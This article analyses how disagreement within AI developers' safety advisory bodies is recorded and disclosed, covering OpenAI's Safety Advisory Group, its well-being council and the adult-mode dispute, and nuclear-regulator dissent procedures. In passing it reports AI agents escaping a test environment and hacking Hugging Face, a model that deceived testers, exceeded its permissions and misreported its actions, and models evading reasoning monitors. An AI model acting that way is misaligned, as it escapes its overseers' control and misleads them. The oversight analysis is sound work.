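# Dissent and public disclosure of disagreement within AI developers' safety advisory bodies

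## What safety advisory bodies are and how their disagreements can become public

Companies that build the most advanced AI systems, including OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and Google, must repeatedly decide whether a new model is safe enough to release, or even to use inside the company. They take advice from their own staff, outside experts and organisations that check their work under contract. A safety advisory body is a group that makes recommendations on these decisions but cannot make or block them. The decision-maker, usually the chief executive or a board, may accept or reject the advice. Dissent is a stated disagreement with either the group's conclusion or what the company does after hearing it.

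Companies seek advice they are free to ignore partly because they lack expertise. Engineers can count how often a chatbot's users mention suicide, but they need a clinician to tell them how the chatbot should reply. Companies keep the final decision partly so that advisers can't delay a release, and if one person makes that decision, it is clear who is responsible for the result. Companies may also want the reassurance that a panel of respected names gives customers and regulators, and they give up little if they don't have to follow its advice. That motive is hard to prove in any particular case, but the suspicion of it is why outsiders care what happens when advisers object.

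### Who gives the advice

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) is made up of employees. Under the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's rulebook for models that could cause severe harm, the SAG reads the test results for a new model and recommends whether its safeguards are sufficient for release. The company's leadership appoints the members and makes the final decision. People in such a group know the systems well and routinely see confidential material, but they depend on the company they advise for their jobs.

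In October 2025 OpenAI set up an outside expert council on mental health, whose members include people from Harvard Medical School, Georgia Tech and Northwestern University. Its announcement, *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), says the members' role is to "advise us, pose questions" and that the company remains responsible for its own decisions. Advisers like these have careers elsewhere, which should make it easier for them to disagree with the company, but they depend on it to show them what they are judging.

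A contracted reviewer examines one piece of a company's work and writes up the result. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed an Anthropic report arguing that the company's Claude Opus 4 models posed very little risk of sabotage. Sabotage here means harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the reviewers read the unredacted text, asked for further evidence and interviewed an employee to check the company's answers. They could publish an opinion but could not stop Anthropic from releasing a model.

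OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is a committee of the board of the nonprofit that controls the company. A memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI promises the SSC an effective right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee may halt a release even where the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. Leadership weighs the SAG's recommendations but must, at least on paper, follow the SSC's decision to delay a release.

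### Who disagrees with whom

News reports often conflate three kinds of disagreement. Members of an advisory body may disagree with one another, leaving some with a minority view, which rejects the conclusion the group adopts. The body may also disagree with the decision-maker. Finally, an individual employee, who may not sit on any advisory body, may object to what the company is doing. A vote count shows a split among members, but identifying a disagreement with the company requires comparing the body's advice with the decision. An employee's objection may be recorded only in a message to a manager.

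Members of an advisory panel can disagree with one another or with the company they advise. Suppose a company asks a panel of seven whether to launch a chatbot for lonely teenagers. If all seven say no and the company launches it a week later, the whole panel disagrees with the company, but the minutes record a 7–0 vote with no dissent. If the panel instead votes 4–3 in favour and the company launches the chatbot, the company has followed the panel's advice, though three advisers think it is making a serious mistake. The headline "Advisers split over teen chatbot" would be fair in the second case but badly misleading in the first.

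Real reports are seldom detailed enough to tell these cases apart. In September 2026 OpenAI held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model, and Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, attributed the delay to concerns voiced by the company's researchers. That description would fit a few worried individuals, a divided SAG, or a unanimous SAG whose advice the leadership took.

### How a disagreement gets out

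The most orderly route is a published minority view, in which the members who lost the argument set out their reasons beside the majority's, as dissenting judges do on an appeal court. A contracted reviewer's report can serve much the same purpose by letting readers compare a developer's claim with an objection to it. Anthropic released *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) with two reviews, one from inside the company and one from METR. METR agreed that the risk was very low but disagreed with part of the report's reasoning, because it thought the model might pursue bad aims "instinctually", without writing down any reasoning for Anthropic's monitors to catch.

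A company can also give its own account. OpenAI did so over GPT-6.1 Astra, whose safety "didn't quite meet the bar", according to the company's head of safety systems. However, Beaumont noted that the Wall Street Journal reported the story first. Such accounts call for some caution because a company has more reason to describe the advice it took than to volunteer the advice it refused.

Some employees resign and say why. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team on the long-term dangers of advanced AI, left in May 2024 and wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power for its research. He added that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products". According to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024), chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman felt obliged to answer him in public within days. A resignation statement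 carries weight because its author has given up a job, but it is still one person's account, and that person can no longer see what happens inside the company.

An open letter addresses the company and the public at once. In October 2026 Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just fired, posted a letter to a board committee (the SSC), an advisory group (the SAG) and the company's Mission Advisory Council. The letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, defended close work with outside safety organisations and warned that the dismissals had frightened former colleagues. OpenAI replied that it had fired the three for mishandling sensitive information, not for raising concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. Although the letter was addressed to these three bodies, the dispute is between individuals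 and the company.

A leak is disclosure to outsiders, usually journalists, without the company's permission. The well-being council's unanimous advice on an "adult mode" for ChatGPT reached the public through the press. Leaks can reveal information that would not come out through any authorised route, but readers usually cannot tell who the source is or what they left out. Leaks can also damage the cause they seem to support. Korbak and colleagues denied leaking a story about new AI designs that would be harder for humans to monitor, and said the story had undermined their attempt to get companies to agree on limits for such designs.

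Employees and companies may also report to a public authority, and the report can stay private until the authority acts on it. In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their isolated environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in October and sued in November. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the complaint states that OpenAI had told the attorney general's office of more than 80 occasions on which it lost control of agents during testing. These are incidents the company reported, not confirmed attacks or advisers' objections, and no court has ruled on the case. But a memo of dissent could also pass from a company's files to an investigator and then into a public filing.

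The last route is evidence in court, and the best example comes from the SSC. In November 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) reported an interview with the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings. Six months later, he testified in the lawsuit that Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, had brought against Altman and the company. He said the committee had formally requested a delay twice and that its requests for more information had held up other models. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring, quotes the transcript. Former board members also described their worries about safety processes at that trial, according to Courthouse News. Sworn testimony is hard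 to dismiss, but it comes late and only if somebody sues, and the lawyers choose the questions.

### Two promises that are easy to confuse

Advisers who want to use one of these routes may be restricted by a confidentiality duty or a non-disparagement clause. A confidentiality duty is a contractual or legal duty not to reveal specified information. A non-disparagement clause is a promise not to criticise the company, even using information that is already public. An adviser who publicly praises the company for delaying a new model by six weeks at the panel's request would breach a confidentiality duty if the delay was secret. An adviser who calls the company's published safety report "careless work" reveals no secret but would breach a non-disparagement clause.

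A reviewer can accept the first promise without the second. METR signed a nondisclosure agreement with Anthropic, which checked the 2025 review before publication. By METR's account, both sides understood the check as protection against leaks of confidential information, and Anthropic changed nothing. Apollo Research, another organisation that tests AI models, negotiated a similar arrangement before it began work inside OpenAI in November 2026. The terms quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* allow OpenAI to ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to ask for a cut simply because a finding is unfavourable.

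Some employment contracts have also required silence. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* reported Altman's statement that in May 2024 OpenAI removed clauses that required employees to stay silent and let the company take back stock options.

Confidentiality alone can weaken criticism. METR could publish the list of assumptions it had asked Anthropic to confirm, but not Anthropic's answers. A critic in that position may disagree publicly but be unable to show all of the evidence.

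### Should the deliberations be private?

Companies have good reasons to keep these deliberations private. Advisers who expect to be quoted in a newspaper tend to hedge or perform, and a company needs them to raise alarming, half-formed concerns while there is still time to act. Companies also need to protect trade secrets. The passages that Anthropic cut from its sabotage report covered matters such as how it trains its models and filters their training data, and METR, which had seen the originals, judged the cuts justified on balance. Publishing a committee's debate about how to bypass a model's safeguards would also be a security risk, because readers could use it as instructions.

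Reviewers also gain access by agreeing to secrecy. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the reviewers access to their most capable internal models and much unpublished information. In return, each company could redact its own information or withdraw without a public announcement. METR acknowledged that it had sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions, and that its need for good relations with the companies had affected these decisions.

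The case for publication starts with the fact that a company can cite its advisers as a reason for trust while outsiders don't know what they advised or whether the company listened. Before Kolter testified, the public record did not show whether, or how often, OpenAI's SSC had objected. His testimony resolved little about later events. After the Hugging Face attack, Not For Private Gain wrote that it did not know whether the SSC had played any role in the decisions that led to the attack, or whether OpenAI had told the committee about earlier failures to contain its agents.

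The arguments for secrecy apply more strongly to the details of a disagreement than to its outcome. Disclosing that a committee asked for two delays and got them would not help a competitor or an attacker. The need for candour is a harder objection, because members may soften their advice if they know that even the result will be made public, but it applies much more strongly to disclosing who said what. Partial disclosure is also possible. A reviewer can read the full text and vouch for the cuts, as METR did. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) proposed sharing critical safety information about systems that companies use internally with selected recipients, such as cleared staff and government agencies. Somebody outside the company could then check the information, but the public would have to rely on that check.

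Three questions give a more precise picture of deliberations than the labels "open" and "secret", and they apply equally to a staff group, a council, a reviewer or a lone employee. The first is whether the record includes only the conclusion or also the vote, the minority's reasons and the company's response. The second is who receives that record, such as the chief executive, the board, other staff or a regulator. The third is who may publish it, and whether they need the company's consent.

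## OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group: what the written rules do with a split opinion

The rules for OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group take up a single page, Appendix B of the Preparedness Framework that the company published in April 2025. It covers who sits on the group, who decides on its behalf and who may overrule it. The April 2025 text doesn't provide for a vote count or a minority report, so a unanimous recommendation can look the same as one with narrow support to anyone who wasn't present for the discussion.

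The SAG works mostly from documents. Before a release, OpenAI staff test the model in three areas (biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research) and send the SAG the results in a Capabilities Report. If the model crosses a danger threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the protections against each, and the risk that remains. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The SAG can then recommend release, ask for more evidence that the safeguards work, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose stronger ones or a more limited release.

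OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the post announcing the rules, described the group's members as "internal safety leaders". The company wants their advice to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk of severe harm. This request is reasonable, but it encourages the group to fix a release rather than oppose it.

### Appendix B, step by step

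OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, appoints the SAG's members and chair. Members serve for one year, and leadership may reappoint them. OpenAI presents this as a way to mix experience with fresh perspectives, and it may well be, but it also means that a member who wants a second year needs the approval of the person whose plans the group reviews.

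The chair "makes any final decisions needed for the SAG". "Needed" could mean that the chair decides only when the members can't agree, or that the chair decides every case and the other members only advise the chair, who is also an adviser. The appendix doesn't settle which reading is right, since it contains no voting rule, quorum or minimum number of members.

The group then sends leadership its recommendation, the applicable risks and its rationale. Leadership makes the final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk. It may also act without the SAG, because the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'", meaning that it can't block a decision by failing to finish its work. This clause lets leadership act quickly, which can improve safety. For example, leadership can shut down a released model that is helping someone build a weapon without first convening the group.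 But the clause also applies outside emergencies and to decisions that don't make a model safer.

The board sits above leadership and may reverse a decision or order a different course. Its safety committee, the SSC, receives "visibility into processes" and can review decisions and demand reports. The SSC also has the power to halt a release, but it can't use that power unless it learns of a reason to.

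### What the board used to receive

The first version of the framework, a beta issued in December 2023 (OpenAI, 2023), dealt with that difficulty better. The SAG's chair forwarded each case to leadership, "sharing also with the BoD" (the board of directors) and with the Preparedness team, the staff who ran the tests. Each case included a draft of possible next steps and the reasons for them. The beta doesn't require the copies to go out at the same moment, but it treats forwarding and sharing as one step, and the board didn't have to wait for leadership's decision.

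The board was also to receive appropriate documentation "without needing to proactively ask", and the Preparedness team had to send a monthly report to the SAG, leadership and the board. Leadership was to consult the board when it appointed the SAG's members and chair. The April 2025 appendix contains none of these provisions. It lets the SSC require information but doesn't entitle it to a copy of each recommendation.

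OpenAI's list of changes describes the new governance text as a clarification and doesn't mention that the text no longer promises directors the copies. OpenAI may have had good reasons to drop the promise. The SSC didn't exist in December 2023, and a specialised committee that can demand reports may need fewer of them by default. OpenAI also expected to release models more often, which could have given directors too much to read. The company may even have kept sending the copies. Still, a promise to send a document is more useful to a director than a right to ask for it, since the director may not know that the document exists.

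The beta gave dissenters little formal protection. The chair had the same final say, leadership had the same freedom to act alone, and a split among the members did not have to be recorded. The beta came closest to requiring opposing arguments in its rule that proposals to change the framework itself include a summary of the evidence against the change. Proposals to release a model had no such requirement.

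Later documents haven't filled the gap. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, commits the company to writing down why a model's risks are acceptable. That justification must cover the foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold, and the SAG's recommendations are to inform it "as available and appropriate". A dissenting member's argument could appear there as a caveat, with no mention that anyone had voted on it. The document refers readers back to Appendix B for detail on how the company decides about releases. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

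In the April 2025 framework, OpenAI said it expected to update the document before any of its models reached "Critical" capability, the highest danger level. By September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* had announced that the Astra model had reached that level in cybersecurity, but the announcement still linked to the April 2025 framework. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described determinations that "may be reviewed" with the SAG, under the SSC's oversight. This wording is looser than the 2025 text, which makes the SAG responsible for assessing every deployment that the framework covers.

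### A vote of five to two

In an invented case, OpenAI has built a model that is very good at finding security flaws in software and wants to release it on Thursday. Five of the SAG's seven members think the safeguards against criminal use need another month of testing, while the other two think they are good enough.

If the chair is one of the five, the SAG will presumably recommend more testing. Leadership can accept the advice or release the model on Thursday anyway, which would overrule the five and give the two members in the minority the outcome they wanted.

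Suppose the chair is one of the two advisers who favour release. Appendix B does not oblige the chair to side with the majority, so the chair can make the group's final decision in favour of release, and leadership can follow that recommendation. The company will then appear on file to have listened to its safety advisers, even though five of the seven thought the release was a mistake. A sensible chair would hesitate to do this, and colleagues would surely notice.

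In both versions, OpenAI promises to document the relevant reports made to the SAG and the SAG's "decision and reasoning". The file should therefore include the test results, the account of the safeguards, the recommendation and the argument for it. It doesn't have to include how many members took each side, their names or the minority's reasons, though the chair could choose to add them. The appendix also doesn't require leadership to explain to the SAG in writing why it rejected the advice.

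Members who disagree with the chair, however many there are, can argue their case before the decision and ask the group to seek further tests or an outside expert's opinion. They can't insist on either, because the chair has the last word. They can also go to the chief executive or a director, but they aren't guaranteed a hearing. Like any employee, they can use OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy to report a suspected violation of the framework or a problem with how the company carries it out. That policy suits a complaint about a skipped test better than a disagreement over whether a completed test was reassuring, because if the chair followed the procedure and judged the risk differently, it isn't clear what the members would be reporting.

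The SSC can ask for the SAG's file and an explanation, and the board can reverse the release. The April 2025 text doesn't require anyone to tell the directors that the group was divided, or even that leadership had overruled it. Under the 2023 beta, the directors would have received the case and the chair's proposed next steps, which would have exposed an override. This wouldn't have helped them much if the chair had sided with the minority.

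Other employees may request and receive a summary of the test results and of the SAG's recommendation on capability levels and safeguards, with limits for highly sensitive information. An employee could use this to work out that a model had been released without the extra month of testing the SAG wanted. But the summary wouldn't reveal a split within the SAG, even if the chair's view had prevailed over those of five colleagues. Employees who receive the summary don't thereby have permission to publish it.

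The public gets less information. For major deployments, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, its results in each danger area and its reasoning for the decision to deploy, subject to redaction. The company can give that reasoning without mentioning what the SAG recommended. If leadership takes the five members' advice and holds the model back, the promise doesn't clearly apply, since there is no deployment.

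If a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements, but it must publicly acknowledge doing so. Leadership may overrule the SAG without any such acknowledgement. Given the rule on competitors, OpenAI evidently considered at least some public admissions of this kind practical.

### What happened to an earlier safety board

Written rules don't show how often such conflicts occur. The best-documented ones involve an older body, the Deployment Safety Board, which OpenAI and its largest investor, Microsoft, set up to review powerful models before either company deployed them. Unlike the SAG, the board was supposed to approve models before deployment, so it wasn't strictly an advisory body. The disputes concern whether people bypassed it.

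According to Keach Hagey's biography of Sam Altman, *The Optimist* (2025), Altman told OpenAI's directors at a meeting in the winter of 2022 that the joint safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, then a director, asked for the documentation and found that the safety board had approved only one. Hagey also reports that Microsoft tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval, and that a director heard about it from an employee in a corridor rather than from Altman. In 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had told the *New York Times* about the test in India. Microsoft at first disputed his account.

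A third episode concerned a later model, GPT-4 Turbo. By Hagey's account, Altman told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that the legal department had decided the model didn't need the safety board's review. Murati checked with the company's top lawyer, who denied having said so. Several of the sources for these accounts had fallen out with Altman, and the directors among them had tried to remove him, so they had reason to remember his conduct unfavorably. But their complaints are specific enough that a document or a colleague could have contradicted them.

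These episodes matter for the SAG because they show that a power to approve releases is of little use if an executive can say that approval has been given, or isn't needed, and nobody checks. Toner caught the discrepancy because she asked to see the paperwork. In the invented case, a director who asked for the same paperwork under the 2025 rules could learn that leadership had ignored the SAG, but might never learn that the chair had ignored it.

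### The dispute over the Preparedness team

In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team the month before. OpenAI disputes this, as Constantin noted a day after the first reports in an update to *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026). A spokesperson told the Indian outlet ETV Bharat, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team" (*OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026). The spokesperson added that the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, who all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

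The two accounts are closer than the headlines suggest. According to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had distributed the work among existing groups, with different ones handling cyber and biological risks, but didn't claim that the work had stopped. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, defended the restructuring as "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development". The remaining dispute is whether several specialists under one head of safety still amount to a team.

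That question would have been urgent under the 2023 beta, which made the Preparedness team a second channel to the directors, independent of the SAG's chair. The team ran the tests, received a copy of each case the chair sent to leadership, could ask the SAG for an urgent review, and wrote the monthly report that went to the board. Appendix B of the 2025 version gives the team no role by name, so breaking it up wouldn't violate that appendix. OpenAI had removed the formal channel from the text more than a year before anyone reported that the team had been broken up.

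Integration has advantages, since a biologist who sits with the people building a model will hear about problems sooner than one who waits for a report. But specialists in separate groups may each see only one part of the risk, and more of what they find passes through a single manager before it reaches the SAG. Staff seem to have been uneasy. One source told the *Financial Times* of "a bubbling sense of anxiety that they're not focused enough on the ball", as quoted by CTech. The remark came from one anonymous person at a company that was losing several senior people at the time, and it isn't evidence of any particular split in the SAG.

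### Who advised against GPT-6.1 Astra?

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but held it back, which is the kind of decision the SAG exists for. Jain said this was because the model had done worse than its predecessors on deception and was more inclined to exceed its permissions, according to *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026). *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reported that in some tests the model didn't accurately disclose what it had done.

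Neither Jackson nor Rai mentions the SAG. Jain's explanation doesn't cover what the group recommended, whether its members agreed, or whether leadership acted before the group had finished, and no other public account appears to either.

The framework suggests that the SAG should have had a document to review. It calls for safeguards against misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend, when OpenAI uses a model with High cybersecurity capability on a large scale internally. It also mentions a separate Safeguards Report on misalignment, but only as a potential response to the risk of AI that carries out long tasks without human direction. The company had just rated Astra as Critical in cybersecurity. If GPT-6.1 Astra was at least as capable, its deceptiveness and its habit of exceeding instructions bore directly on whether its safeguards were adequate. This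 is an inference from the rules, which also let leadership decide without waiting.

The episode shows that OpenAI will give up a launch at some loss to itself, but it doesn't prove that the advisory system works. The SAG's influence would be clearer in a case where it advised against a launch that leadership wanted. If there has been such a case, OpenAI hasn't published it.

### How nuclear regulators record a disagreement

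Other organisations that handle dangerous technology keep a separate record of overruled opinions. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear power plants, does this through its Differing Professional Opinion procedure, set out in Management Directive 10.159.

An NRC employee who believes the agency has taken the wrong position on a technical matter first tries to settle it with a supervisor. If that fails, the employee files a written statement describing the agency's position, their own position and the likely consequences of leaving things as they are. The programme manager checks that the submission qualifies and it then goes to a panel, one member of which the employee can propose. The panel meets the employee, agrees on a summary of the concerns, investigates and writes a report. A senior official decides the case in writing, and the employee can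 appeal to a higher official. The NRC publishes a short summary of the outcome and can release the full file if the employee wishes.

The agency also has a quicker process called non-concurrence. An employee who is responsible for signing off on a document can decline and explain why in writing. Those responsible for the document must respond in writing, and the exchange is kept with the document. This is closer to what the outvoted members of the invented SAG would need. Leadership and the board would receive their objection and the response along with the recommendation, and the release could still go ahead on Thursday.

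Michael Peck's case shows the value and limits of the longer process. Peck had been the NRC's senior resident inspector at Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant on the Californian coast. In 2013 he filed a differing opinion arguing that Diablo Canyon should shut down until the agency had established that the plant's equipment could survive the shaking nearby faults might produce. The agency rejected his view, and he appealed. The Associated Press obtained his filing and reported on it in August 2014, while the appeal was pending. The following month, more than a year after Peck filed, the NRC rejected the appeal and made the documents public. Anyone can now read his argument beside the agency's reply and judge its merits.

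Employees with a formal right to dissent may still be afraid to use it. An internal Nuclear Regulatory Commission study of reprisal, completed in 2018, found that fear of retaliation still discouraged some employees from raising differing views. In 2016, seven of the agency's engineers who were worried about an electrical weakness in nuclear plants petitioned it as private citizens, using a procedure open to any member of the public. A single petition is limited evidence, but the engineers may have doubted that the internal procedures would be enough.

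An AI developer couldn't copy the NRC's process unchanged. The NRC is a regulator with no product to sell, and its staff have federal employment protections. A reactor stays in place for forty years, but most AI models would be out of use before a fourteen-month review ended. A workable version at OpenAI would probably have to separate recording objections from reviewing them. Members would file objections before the release, leadership would answer within days, and a panel would examine the harder questions afterwards, while there was still time to withdraw the model or fix the next one. Members would also need to be able to object without risking their reappointment, which Appendix B doesn't guarantee.

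### Would a veto help?

A bolder remedy is to take away leadership's power to overrule the SAG. The argument for it is that the person who decides whether to release a model also answers for the company's revenue and competitive position. When OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, Jackson noted, some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. A chief executive under that pressure may not weigh a small chance of catastrophe fairly against the certain loss of customers. So if five of seven specialists think the safeguards are inadequate, the argument goes, their view should be final.

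The argument against a veto is that it would change who gets appointed. At present, leadership can appoint a stubborn sceptic to the SAG because the sceptic can't stop anything. If that person had a veto, leadership would have a strong reason to choose someone more accommodating. Because terms last one year, it could do this without firing anyone, by declining to reappoint a sceptic. Members would also behave differently, since it is easier to write "we are not confident in these safeguards" as advice than when the sentence cancels a launch that hundreds of colleagues have worked on for months. A SAG with a veto might well record fewer objections, and outsiders couldn't tell whether this was because the models were safer or because the members were more agreeable.

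I don't think this reply defeats the case for a veto in general.

The reply applies only while leadership makes the appointments. A veto would be much harder to weaken if the chief executive neither chose nor reappointed the people who held it, and the SSC, a committee of the board, is already closer to that arrangement. Making sure the SSC knows when to use its veto would add more than giving the SAG one as well. Jackson would go further and give the decision to governments, arguing that no private company should judge whether its own model is safe enough to release. That would solve the problem of appointments inside OpenAI, but a government would still need to know what the company's experts had thought.

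A more modest rule would leave the final decision with leadership but require it, before a contested release, to send the SSC the SAG's recommendation, the objections of any member who disagreed with it, and leadership's response. In the invented case, the directors would then see the five members' views even if the chair had agreed with the other two. The rule wouldn't prevent a bad release if the directors read the file and did nothing, or if members had withheld their objections because they were worried about next year's appointments.

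## OpenAI's well-being council and adult mode: unanimous advice that became public through the press

OpenAI's dispute with its outside advisers on mental health became public, while any disputes its Safety Advisory Group has had with leadership over a release have stayed inside the company. In January 2026, OpenAI told the outside advisers it was going ahead with "adult mode", a planned feature that would let ChatGPT write erotica for adults, and they unanimously opposed it. The *Wall Street Journal* reported this in March. OpenAI shelved the feature later that month, though it is hard to say how much the advisers influenced the decision.

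### Eight experts and no published terms

OpenAI announced its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI on 14 October 2025, two months after two parents sued the company over their 16-year-old son's conversations with ChatGPT before his suicide. The eight members were David Bickham, who studies young people and social media at Boston Children's Hospital; Mathilde Cerioli, a neuroscientist at a nonprofit concerned with children and AI; Munmun De Choudhury, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech; Tracy Dennis-Tiwary, a psychologist at Hunter College; Sara Johansen, who founded a digital mental health clinic at Stanford; David Mohr, who directs a centre for behavioural technology at Northwestern; Andrew Przybylski, who studies technology and behaviour at Oxford; and Robert Ross, a former paediatrician who had run a large health foundation in California.

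An Ars Technica article, *OpenAI unveils “wellness” council; suicide prevention expert not included*, objected that the council had no suicide prevention expert. It also noted that Ross had already advised a commission on OpenAI's nonprofit, and that De Choudhury had earlier spoken favourably of AI companionship. OpenAI also took medical advice from a separate network of clinicians, some of them specialists in crisis intervention, who were testing how ChatGPT responded to people in difficulty.

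The council was to meet regularly to discuss how ChatGPT should behave in sensitive situations. OpenAI gave one example of advice it had used. Before the council formally existed, individual members had helped the company choose which parental controls to build first and how to word the alert a parent receives when a teenager seems to be in distress. OpenAI kept the final decision. It did not say how the council would reach a common view, whether anyone would write that view down, or whether the company had to respond to the members.

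The announcement also gives no terms on pay, confidentiality or public comment, and OpenAI does not appear to have published any elsewhere. Members may well have signed agreements on these points, so outsiders can't tell whether a member who stays silent is keeping a promise, is protecting a useful working relationship or has nothing to add.

By June 2026 the same web page, still dated October 2025, listed six members. It no longer included Johansen or Przybylski, and it gave no reason.

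### From Altman's post to the January meeting

Hours after OpenAI introduced the council, Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would allow more adult content, "like erotica for verified adults" (quoted in Futurism). The company scheduled the feature for December. The post surprised many OpenAI staff and executives, and it came a week after the council's first session. According to Fortune (2025), Altman had said in August that the company had resisted the temptation to add a "sex bot avatar" to ChatGPT. He now responded to critics by saying that OpenAI was not the world's "elected moral police".

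The *Journal* published the fullest account of what followed, which Hindustan Times republished as *OpenAI’s Bid to Allow X-rated Talk Is Freaking Out Its Own Advisers*. Council members expressed strong reservations about the plan, and OpenAI then told them it would proceed regardless. When they met company representatives in January for an update, they were "unanimous—and furious", according to people familiar with the matter.

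The council's main objections were that erotic conversation could make users emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find ways to access adult mode. One member, thinking of users who had taken their own lives after forming intense bonds with the chatbot, said that OpenAI risked building a "sexy suicide coach".

The council had earlier expressed reservations about launching adult mode, and OpenAI had rejected its advice. When the council met in January, it was protesting a decision the company had already made rather than advising on whether to launch.

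That same month OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a vice president in charge of product policy who had opposed adult mode. The company accused her of sexual discrimination against a male colleague. She called the accusation "absolutely false", and OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. Newser's *OpenAI Fires VP Who Wasn't on Board With 'Adult Mode'*, a summary of the *Journal*'s February report on the case, mentions that members of the well-being council had also pushed back. Readers therefore knew in February that some advisers objected, but not that the council was unanimous.

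### Delayed, then shelved

OpenAI had already moved the launch from December to the first quarter of 2026, and in early March it postponed the launch again. A spokesperson told Axios, in a statement reproduced in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*, that the company wanted to work on things that mattered to more users, such as intelligence and personality. The spokesperson said OpenAI still believed in treating adults like adults, but "getting the experience right will take more time". The statement did not mention the council. When the *Journal* published its account of the January meeting later that month, OpenAI still maintained that it had delayed the feature and would release it eventually.

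OpenAI held that position for a few more days. On 25 March the *Financial Times* reported that the company had put adult mode on hold with no timetable. OpenAI told the newspaper that it wanted to do long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding. When the AFP news agency asked for more, OpenAI said it had "nothing further to add", according to Malay Mail's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot amid rising safety and reputational concerns* (2026).

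The feature was still on hold in September, when Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that it had no launch date and that ChatGPT's ordinary restrictions on erotic content still applied.

The council may have influenced OpenAI's decision, since the research the company promised is on emotional attachment, the council's first worry. But OpenAI had several other reasons to stop. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reports that models OpenAI trained on sexual material also produced scenes of incest and bestiality that were difficult to filter out. Some investors saw a "relatively small upside" compared with the damage the product could do to the company's reputation. OpenAI was also closing its video app, Sora, that same week as part of a retreat from side projects.

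The Next Web's headline includes the advisers among those who revolted, but Malay Mail's account of the *Financial Times* report and BusinessToday's *OpenAI shelves erotic chatbot plans indefinitely amid safety fears, investor pushback* mention only staff and investors. OpenAI hasn't said whether the council's advice was decisive or just one more reason to drop a product that was already in trouble.

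### How often the age check failed

The council's warning about minors depended on how often OpenAI mistook them for adults, which the company could measure. OpenAI estimates users' ages from their behavior in ChatGPT, and at one point this system was classifying minors as adults about 12% of the time, according to the *Journal*'s sources. If that rate held across ChatGPT's roughly 100 million weekly users under 18, the system would have treated about 12 million of them as adults.

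That figure overstates how many would have ended up in erotic chats, since most would not have looked for them. BusinessToday reports that the feature would probably also have required users to verify their age. But a teenager who wants to get past an age check will behave differently from one who doesn't know it exists.

Other reports put the error at "over 10%" or "approximately 10 per cent", and The Next Web takes this to mean that the system could misclassify one user in ten. That is a different quantity, because an overall error rate also counts adults mistaken for children. Those mistakes inconvenience adults, but the council was worried about children being mistaken for adults.

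OpenAI replied that its system performed about as well as others in the industry and that no such system would ever be foolproof. Both claims may be true, but they would be easier to assess if the company published its error rates. It apparently still hadn't done so five months later, when it launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, which relies on the same kind of age prediction. Child safety specialists complained that they had seen no published figures for how often it mistakes minors for adults or adults for minors, according to 24tv.ua's *ChatGPT для подростков уже запущен, но у экспертов есть серьезные сомнения*, which draws on interviews from Bonifacic (2026), *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*.

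### The case for going ahead

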